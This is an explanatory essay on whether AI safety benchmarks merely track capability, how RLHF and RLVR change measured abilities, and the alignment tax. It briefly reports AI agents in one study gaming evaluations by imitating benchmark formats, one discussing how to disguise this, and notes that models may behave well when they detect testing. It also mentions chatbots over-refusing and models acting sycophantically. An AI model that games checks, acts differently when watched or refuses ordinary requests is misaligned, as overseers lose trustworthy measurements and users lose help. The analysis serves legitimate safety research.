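### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned the idea into a test. The group included both Hendrycks and Mazeika, and "safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They define AI safety as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general advances in capability. To find out which goals meet that definition, they examined benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. The method has four steps:

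1. Score a group of models on several capability benchmarks and put the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every benchmark then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so none dominates just because its scores are more spread out.
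3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. In symbols, if B is the standardised table, it is the vector w of length 1 that gives B × w the largest possible variance. Each model's entry in B × w is its capability score.
4. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation with the capability scores. This compares the order of the models on the two measures. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

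The five models below and their scores are invented. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear.

| Invented model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truth quiz | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 55 | −1.5 | 35 | 50 | 75 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.5 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −1.0 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
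| D | 60 | 65 | 1.0 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 2.0 | 55 | 70 | 30 |
| Correlation with capability | | | | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

Maths scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 14.1, so B's score of 40 becomes −0.71. Its knowledge score is average and becomes 0. Because there are only two tests and their scores are positively correlated, the first principal component gives each a weight of about 0.71. B's capability score is therefore 0.71 × (−0.71 + 0), or −0.5. C scores higher than B in maths but has a lower capability score because its knowledge score is much lower. The component captures 85% of the variance in the two tests.

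The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the truth quiz, only D and E change places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A company that built E could advertise its quiz score as a safety improvement over A, although the score rose along with E's maths and knowledge. The company would have less reason to mention E's sycophancy, which was worse than A's.

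### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to converse and follow instructions. The first principal component captured 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. The resulting capability score correlated closely with computing power (0.965 for base models).

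For comparison, they note that maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82, and that their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of the results for chat models:

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
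| Answers questions about long passages | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives good answers in conversation, as judged by AI models | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answers graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Wins users' votes against other chatbots | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
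| Resists jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Does not seek power in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 |
| Does not repeat the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues included QuALITY and GPQA because researchers had used them to study scalable oversight, but concluded that both are just capability benchmarks, as are the tests based on human preferences. The conclusion about preference tests makes sense if alignment means trying to do what people intend, because someone voting for the better of two answers rewards ability as well as effort. Instruction-following falls in between. Following simple instructions had a correlation of 0.58 with capability, compared with only 0.16 for following rules that a user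 is trying to get the model to break.

The two moral benchmarks near opposite ends of the table suggest a difference between knowing and doing, because more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but more inclined to agree with whatever the user thought. Ren and colleagues mention this distinction but warn against relying on it without measurement, because they think plausible distinctions often fail. Their main evidence comes from adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes. Researchers often defend work on it as a study of the worst case and therefore separate from general ability. That argument would cover two tests of image models that gave very different results. Performance on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to images altered by an attacker had a correlation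 of −0.42.

A better choice of measure can sometimes separate safety from capability. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and one common measure of it is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, the score is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is smaller for models that are nearly always right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, while a model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 80% sure gets a better score, 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, despite its worse calibration. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. When they measured only the calibration part, the correlation dropped to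 0.20.

In summarizing their study, Ren and colleagues describe resistance to jailbreaks as having a low correlation with capability. This is true of chat models, but for base models the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks written by people was −0.79. A likely reason is that base models have not been trained to refuse, so the more capable ones are better at giving harmful help. Whether jailbreak resistance counts as separate from capability therefore depends on how developers trained the models in the sample.

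### Leaving some problems to scale

The study's practical advice comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that clever methods tend to do worse than methods that make good use of growing computing power. Adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue in a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve and leave the rest to capabilities researchers. They worry that safety teams may have little computing power when AI systems begin to automate AI research, and don't want those teams to use it to make models smarter.

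This reverses the case for a negative alignment tax, which favours safety work that also makes products better. Hendrycks and his colleagues would say that companies will do that work anyway. But the post by adamk and colleagues also says the ideal would be to find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability, which brings the two positions closer. If someone invented a training method that made jailbreak resistance rise with scale, its correlation with capability would go up, and safety researchers could move on to something else. So whether a safety problem is separable depends on current methods, and good research may change that.

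### Newer models

These correlations are now dated. They come from open models released in 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, which were clearly behind OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o even then. No full replication on models from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared, but several narrower studies address parts of the result.

General capability still looks like roughly one thing. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores among frontier models. Safety seems to have several dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but a second group of benchmarks, on recognising harm from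 context, did not show this trade-off. A correlation between capability and "safety" as a whole would therefore mix several different relationships.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, and measured capability by combining two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. (GPQA had been one of the supposed safety benchmarks in 2024.) Models with higher MMLU scores tended to be better at judging whether another agent's behaviour was safe, with a correlation of 0.71 when both kinds of mistake counted equally. But more capable models did not tend to behave more safely themselves. Capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks.

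When Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to about 40 models, the first of those figures shrank to −0.16 and the second rose to 0.34, though both changes could be due to chance. They had already seen an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks disappear as they added models, with the correlation going from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. The 2024 study had more than 18 models, but eight of its 26 chat models came from a single family, Qwen 1.5, and models from one family share much of their training.

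In two other benchmarks, as in the results on behaviour, more capable models were not reliably safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models but also among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly rated and much safer. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

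The newer evidence supports the claim that safe behaviour does not automatically come with capability. It is a much weaker test of the other half of the 2024 result, that scores on some safety benchmarks closely followed capability, because these studies did not rerun most of those benchmarks.

### Comparing models does not isolate a method

A researcher deciding whether to pursue a method wants to know what it does, but Ren and colleagues compared finished models. In the invented example, the truth quiz has a correlation of 0.9 with capability. If a new method added ten points to every model's quiz score and left maths and knowledge unchanged, that would be a pure safety gain, yet the order of the models and the correlation would stay the same. Conversely, a method that improved jailbreak resistance might also improve maths, even if the two were uncorrelated in earlier models.

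Ren and colleagues accept part of this. They say the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on one model, but misleads when people compare different models. They could have simply asked researchers to hold the model fixed, but they think such norms are weak. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise their scores in the easiest way, which is usually to build a more capable model. That pressure is a good reason to distrust a company's safety claims when they rest on such a benchmark, but a weaker reason to reject a controlled experiment that uses one.

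A reader of the companion post, shash42, doubted that the correlations revealed much about the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have applied more safety research to them, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other. People could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received extra safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations do not show causes, that they depend on the choice of models, and that they may not hold for later models or new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method made most sense for models trained with the same techniques. That restriction would remove some of the confounding, but it would also make the correlations less reliable because there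 would be fewer models to compare.

Another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that correlation ignores the size of the differences, and adamk largely agreed. If the most capable model scores only one point higher on a safety benchmark than the least capable, the result would make a weak advertisement, even if the correlation were perfect.

### Average scores and worst cases

It is tempting to read a high correlation as a sign that scale will take care of a problem. This is risky when what matters is a rare failure. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes two differences between ordinary AI research and safety research:

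- Ordinary research shows that a system can do something. Safety research has to show that a system will not do something, even when people are trying to make it.
- Ordinary research reports average performance. Safety research has to put limits on the worst outcomes, including those that are rare and very costly.

A study can test for the right behaviour but report the wrong statistic. For example, it might look for dangerous behaviour but report only how often the model behaved well on average.

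Suppose a model's success rate on a safety benchmark rises from 95% to 99.9% as it becomes more capable. If a million people a day make similar requests, it still fails 1,000 of them. The success rate doesn't show how serious those failures are, and one set of working instructions for a biological weapon matters far more than many slightly rude answers. Even a perfect score is limited evidence. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and a model that got all of them right could still plausibly have a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%, by the usual statistical rule that no failures in n trials is consistent with a rate of up to about 3/n. That calculation also assumes that the questions resemble real use, whereas attackers search for the cases where a model fails. A model might also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested.

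Commercial aviation aims for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Navaie uses this as an analogy rather than a proposed target, because AI researchers lack the long record of comparable failures that would make such a number meaningful. He draws from it the principle that failures that would be more severe and harder to reverse require stronger evidence. Of the ten alignment papers he checked, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share that report worst-case or adversarial results could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

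Ren and colleagues partly anticipated this problem in the 2024 study. They say that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. The companion post also acknowledges that a high correlation may only show that a benchmark has missed the property it was meant to measure. So the correlation of 0.79 for MT-Bench could mean that scale is improving alignment, or that MT-Bench is a poor test of alignment. The correlation alone doesn't show which is true, and safety researchers can safely move on to other problems only if scale is improving alignment.

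### When a low correlation means little

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capability does not show that a safety benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero and be useless. Wang and colleagues found less obvious ways for a safety score to mislead. One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of other agents' behaviour are safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models, even though those five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

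Another of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, gives a model harmful tasks and rates it as safer the less of them it completes. A model that tries to do harm and fails therefore looks as safe as one that partly or wholly refuses. The safest of the 18 models on this measure, Llama 3.1 8B, was also among the weakest on graduate-level science, so some of its apparent safety may have been incompetence. If so, a later version that was equally willing to do harm but more skilled would look less safe, and researchers would record a gain in ability as worse behaviour.

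WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, has a related quirk. Ren and colleagues reversed its scores so that knowing less counts as safer. More capable models know more about most things, so a strong negative correlation with capability was almost inevitable. The correlation still reflects a real problem, since developers who make a model more knowledgeable will have to take extra steps to keep that knowledge from people who would misuse it.

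### Effects on other people's research

The 2022 proposal was about how a piece of research affects AI development. The 2024 test measures only whether benchmark scores rise with the capability of existing models, so it would miss a training trick that other companies copied from a safety paper.

The test also covers only work that has a benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out transparency (which includes much of interpretability), the detection of unusual inputs, and the detection of hidden triggers in models, because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. The test does not measure the investment that a method attracts either, which was much of Oliver's case against RLHF.

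## What human-feedback training does to measured capability

OpenAI and Anthropic each scored models before and after RLHF to isolate its effect. The effect depends on model size, the test, and how many attempts the model gets.

### Three steps, and where capability can change

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using the same three steps it later used for ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate their good answers to about 13,000 prompts. A model can in principle pick up facts or methods this way, although 13,000 examples add very little to the text GPT-3 had already seen. It can also copy a small set of examples too closely. After one pass through the data, the model was already getting worse at predicting answers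 it had not trained on, but OpenAI made 16 passes because people preferred the result.

In the next step the model wrote between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

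loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other answer. The function σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) turns the difference between their scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, it gives the contractor's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

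This step can improve capability only as far as the contractors recognise good work. If they reliably prefer correct proofs to incorrect ones, the scores will favour correct proofs. But Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators often earn a fixed sum per example, which tempts them to put in less effort. They also note that a wrong answer can get a higher rating by sounding confident. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one judge. OpenAI also told them to reward humility, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect is why InstructGPT hedged so much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure.

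In the last step the model answers new prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts it to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this step began. The term with β is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its average, leaving out β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Without the penalty, the model might drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

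For any fixed β, the solution that maximises this average makes π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). So training makes some of the starting model's answers more likely and others less likely. Suppose the starting model gives a prompt's good answer 1% of the time and its bad answer 99% of the time, and the good answer scores one point higher. With β at 0.5, the odds of the good answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 7%. With β at 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the probability rises to 60%.

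The formula doesn't settle whether RLHF can add abilities. Under it, an answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero however high its reward, but language models give every possible string of text some tiny probability.

This step can cause losses because the network uses the same parameters, its adjustable numbers, for every task. A change that improves answers to customers' prompts can harm the model's translation or arithmetic. Optimisation can also go too far. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) divided Anthropic's comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a chatbot against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two gave similar scores early on, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used for training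 was giving clearly higher scores. The chatbot had started to learn what scored well with that particular reward model, which improves neither alignment nor capability.

### InstructGPT: more popular, but worse on some tests

OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt containing examples of instructions and good responses, so careful prompting could have produced part of the improvement. InstructGPT also made things up less often on tasks that called for using only the supplied text, doing so 21% of the time compared with 41% for GPT-3.

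Most of OpenAI's customers wanted something other than knowledge, so the small model's result doesn't show that it knew more than a model over 100 times its size. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their requests, while classification and question answering, which academic benchmarks often test, made up about 18%. OpenAI also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of benchmark-style tasks. This helped about as much as a well-chosen prompt, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

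On academic benchmarks, reinforcement learning did some damage. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on translation from French to English. To repair this, Ouyang and colleagues added another term to the objective:

γ × log π(z)

where z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text and γ sets how much weight it gets. The model then had to keep predicting ordinary text while it learned to please the reward model. This undid most of the damage without making the answers less popular, and HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's. Reading comprehension and translation still lagged behind.

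Increasing the drift penalty worked less well. It greatly reduced the model's reward, and scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, whereas the original training text covers far more.

How much capability a model loses to RLHF therefore depends partly on how developers train it. OpenAI changed the benchmark scores considerably while people's ratings of the model barely moved, which is evidence that the two can be partly separated within one model. Across the field, however, the fix gave other developers a better reason to adopt RLHF because it brought the alignment tax close to zero, even though it mostly restored abilities that GPT-3 already had.

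### The effect of model size

Anthropic's researchers had reason to expect that alignment training would harm the performance of larger models less. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had found that modest alignment measures helped more as models grew and did not harm the performance of large ones. Bai and colleagues then used RLHF on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so that the reward model would learn to score it lower.

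Small models scored lower on a range of language benchmarks after human-feedback training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it included worked examples. Bai and colleagues concluded that large models have essentially no "alignment tax", meaning a loss of capability from alignment training, and often improve.

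The improvement may have been mostly elicitation. If examples in the prompt can close the gap, the training has probably taught the model to do by default what a good prompt would have made it do. Results on code support this. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF that involved hardly any code to models that had already learned Python. The largest model got better at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but a good prompt improved the version without RLHF slightly more. When the prompt contained faulty code, RLHF didn't help.

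Bai and colleagues set the weight on the drift penalty at 0.001. The KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically worth less than 0.1 points of reward. Under the reward model's formula, a gap of 0.1 points means a preference of only 52.5% to 47.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. If so, something else kept the large models' scores from falling, and they suggest that larger networks are less prone to forget old skills when they learn new ones.

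It is hard to say at what model size RLHF stops lowering measured capability and starts raising it. Almost all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was scoring unfamiliar kinds of text when it was applied to small models. The format of the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Still, a researcher who tested RLHF only on small models in 2022 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its effect on the larger models that companies wanted to sell.

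Benchmarks can also miss a loss of usefulness. Some of Anthropic's earlier chatbots recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn, and because crowdworkers had picked out the more harmful answers, the data showed what to avoid but not how to answer a difficult request well. The chatbots could presumably still have given better answers, but their training discouraged it.

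### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on multiple-choice questions from exams written for people. The base model got 73.7% right and the RLHF version got 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed more, but OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from its original training.

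RLHF did change other measures. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, but it improved greatly after RLHF. Its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matched its accuracy, had been good but got much worse.

The formula for the ideal solution suggests how accuracy could stay the same while calibration suffers. Suppose the base model gives one of two answers a probability of 70%, and such answers are right 70% of the time. If that answer scores one point higher than the other and β is 0.5, its odds rise from 2.3 to about 17, a probability of 95%. The model still picks the same answer and is still right 70% of the time, but it is now far too confident. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened. It gave no details of its training method, so outsiders can't tell which part of the process harmed calibration.

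Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores correlate strongly with capability across chat models, and the GPT-4 result qualifies that finding. Human-feedback training raised GPT-4's TruthfulQA score but left its exam average unchanged. A training method can therefore improve one score without the other, even though both rise when developers build bigger models. This is only one case, and OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

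People who argue that the alignment tax is negative attribute much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model to RLHF. That may well be true of how useful people find the model, but it isn't true of its exam results.

### Preferred, right the first time, or right eventually

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Human preference depends on correctness, tone, length and whether the model did what the person asked. Accuracy on one attempt (pass@1) measures only correctness. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

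Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, training makes a model much more reliable at one problem and removes a rare success at another:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solves problem A on one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Solves problem B on one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average for one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average for at least one success in 100 attempts | 93% | 50% |

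Someone asking a chatbot for advice cares about the first attempt, because they have no easy way to pick the best of 100 answers. A software company with good automatic tests can generate 100 programs and keep one that works, so it might prefer the model without human-feedback training. Human raters might prefer either model, since a wrong answer can be friendlier and better written than a correct one.

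### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

Researchers have debated this mostly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to make models reason at length about mathematics and code. Like RLHF, RLVR relies on PPO or its close relatives, but the reward comes from a checker, which gives 1 if the model's final answer is right or its program passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. It uses no human comparisons of answers and no reward model. Evidence about RLVR can therefore show what this kind of optimiser tends to do to a model, but not the effect of training on human approval.

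On one view, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives models abilities they lacked. Supporters of this view, including the developers of DeepSeek-R1, point to models that check their own work, list possibilities and refine their answers over several rounds. The view also has a precedent in games such as Go, where reinforcement learning found strategies that nobody had taught the system.

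Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with versions trained with RLVR. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the RLVR versions did better, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points. But with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version when both had 128 attempts.

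Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were guessing, since a model given enough attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model and the RLVR model had each answered 25 of these. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the RLVR model for 23. The group found a similar pattern for programs, which are harder to get right by luck.

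They also found that the base model was already reasonably likely to produce the reasoning seen in RLVR models, and that six versions of the algorithm gave similar results. They concluded that RLVR, as then practised, made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but often left them able to solve fewer problems overall. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, could instead give the weaker model new ways of reasoning.

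This study is good evidence that a model can score higher on one attempt without gaining new abilities. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't create them, because the models were fairly small, the work dates from April 2025, and Yue and colleagues suggest that more training and longer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities where current methods did not.

Long tasks also complicate the distinction between eliciting an ability and creating one. Suppose a job takes 20 steps in a row, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 95%. The base model could already do each step, so at that level the training only elicited an ability. But the chance of finishing the whole job rises from about one in a million to 36%, and no realistic number of attempts would have revealed that the base model could do it. Whether this counts as a new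 ability is partly a matter of definition, but the difference matters to anyone who uses the model or fears what it might do.

Bai and colleagues had raised the same question about RLHF in 2022. They called it subtle and perhaps ill-defined, but proposed a way to make it more precise. For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Small changes to a model produce this pattern because reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, while KL divergence grows with its square. They suggested that as long as the relationship holds, the model may only be concentrating on a subset of what it could already do, and that a departure from it might be a sign of something new.

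Their programming results don't follow the pattern that Yue and colleagues later found. RLHF improved the largest model's HumanEval score at every number of attempts they tried, up to 100. A good prompt did slightly better than RLHF, so the improvement probably doesn't reflect a wider range of abilities. Without either, the model's answers probably didn't fit what the task required, and 100 attempts were not enough to make up for that.

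If RLHF mainly elicits abilities the base model already has, the base model's size and quality limit how much RLHF can add to AI capability, and most of the work that raises this limit is not alignment research. RLHF could still speed up the field in other ways. Making a model succeed on the first try turns an impressive demonstration into a tool engineers can use every day, including those who build AI. Other developers can also distil a good enough model's answers into their own systems, so releasing the model may spread abilities that publishing the training method would not.

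### Newer attempts to change behaviour alone

RLHF as companies use it changes helpfulness, tone, truthfulness and refusals at once, so it is a poor test of whether someone could improve a model's alignment without changing its abilities. Some newer projects have narrower aims and also look for a "safety tax", another name for the alignment tax.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training GPT-4.1 to report its own hidden objectives. Its scores did not change significantly afterwards on three difficult tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam. The result is encouraging but not very precise. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one extra mistake lowers the score by more than three points. GPT-4.1 also isn't a reasoning model, although the prompts asked it to work step by step. Reasoning models' scores may be more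 vulnerable, because safety training that teaches them to answer or refuse quickly could shorten the reasoning those scores depend on.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, while models were first learning from text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the models read about AI. For one version, they added invented news stories, research papers and fiction in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high, which made up about 1% of the training text. They tested each model by describing tempting situations, such as a chance to make its successor loyal to the current model's goals, and asking it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

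The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra stories chose it 9% of the time. The stories covered the same kinds of situation as those questions, so Tice and colleagues also used questions for which they had written no stories. On these, misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the rate to 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the second.

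The effect lasted through later training, which was the same for all the models and included examples of safe behaviour. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. Oddly, a model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training.

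In one small model, alignment pretraining greatly changed measured alignment and lowered the average score on seven capability tests by at most four percentage points. There was no sign of the capability gain that Bai and colleagues saw with RLHF. Alignment pretraining therefore looks less likely than RLHF to speed up AI, but companies also have less commercial reason to use it. The measure of alignment is also narrow. Choosing the better of two written options shows what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, but the model might act differently during a long task with real tools.

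### Ten alignment failures and a lenient check

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe the automated search, mentioned earlier, for fixes to ten alignment failures. They gave each team of five AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one failure to work on, such as deception, sycophancy or vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model, with about 30 minutes on a single processor for each attempt. It then saw its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

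For each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would get 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they couldn't do well by improving one and neglecting the others. They were not allowed to use distillation, which means copying behaviour from a stronger model. This matters for capability as well as fairness, since Yue and colleagues found that distillation was the way models could gain new abilities.

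The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities".

The detailed results are more mixed. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly lowered scores on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval (a test of following precise instructions, such as a word limit). Eight of the ten winning methods maintained or raised MMLU scores, and seven maintained or raised GSM8K scores. The method for reducing reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) lowered the GSM8K score by ten points. IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

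These methods passed because the check was lenient. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the new score lay entirely below the interval for the old one. With 200 questions and a score of around 70%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the intervals separate only if the score drops by more than roughly 12 or 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

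Any one of the ten falls on IFEval could be chance, but if the methods had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 tries. The results are not fully independent, because they use the same 200 prompts and several share a starting model, but the methods still seem likely to lower IFEval scores. In a few of the 39 attempts that Chen and colleagues classed as cheating, agents built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and one of them discussed how to disguise its imitation of IFEval. None of those attempts came near the top of the rankings.

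OpenAI treated instruction-following as part of alignment in its work on InstructGPT. By that definition, the agents reduced ten alignment failures and made an eleventh, instruction-following, somewhat worse. If instruction-following is a capability instead, the methods had a modest alignment tax, meaning that they made the models safer but slightly less capable. Either way, the methods made models safer without making them generally more capable, which is what people worried about uplift would want.

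In a test closer to commercial practice, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours looking for ways to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best solution scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples, which are unlikely to have taught the model many new skills.

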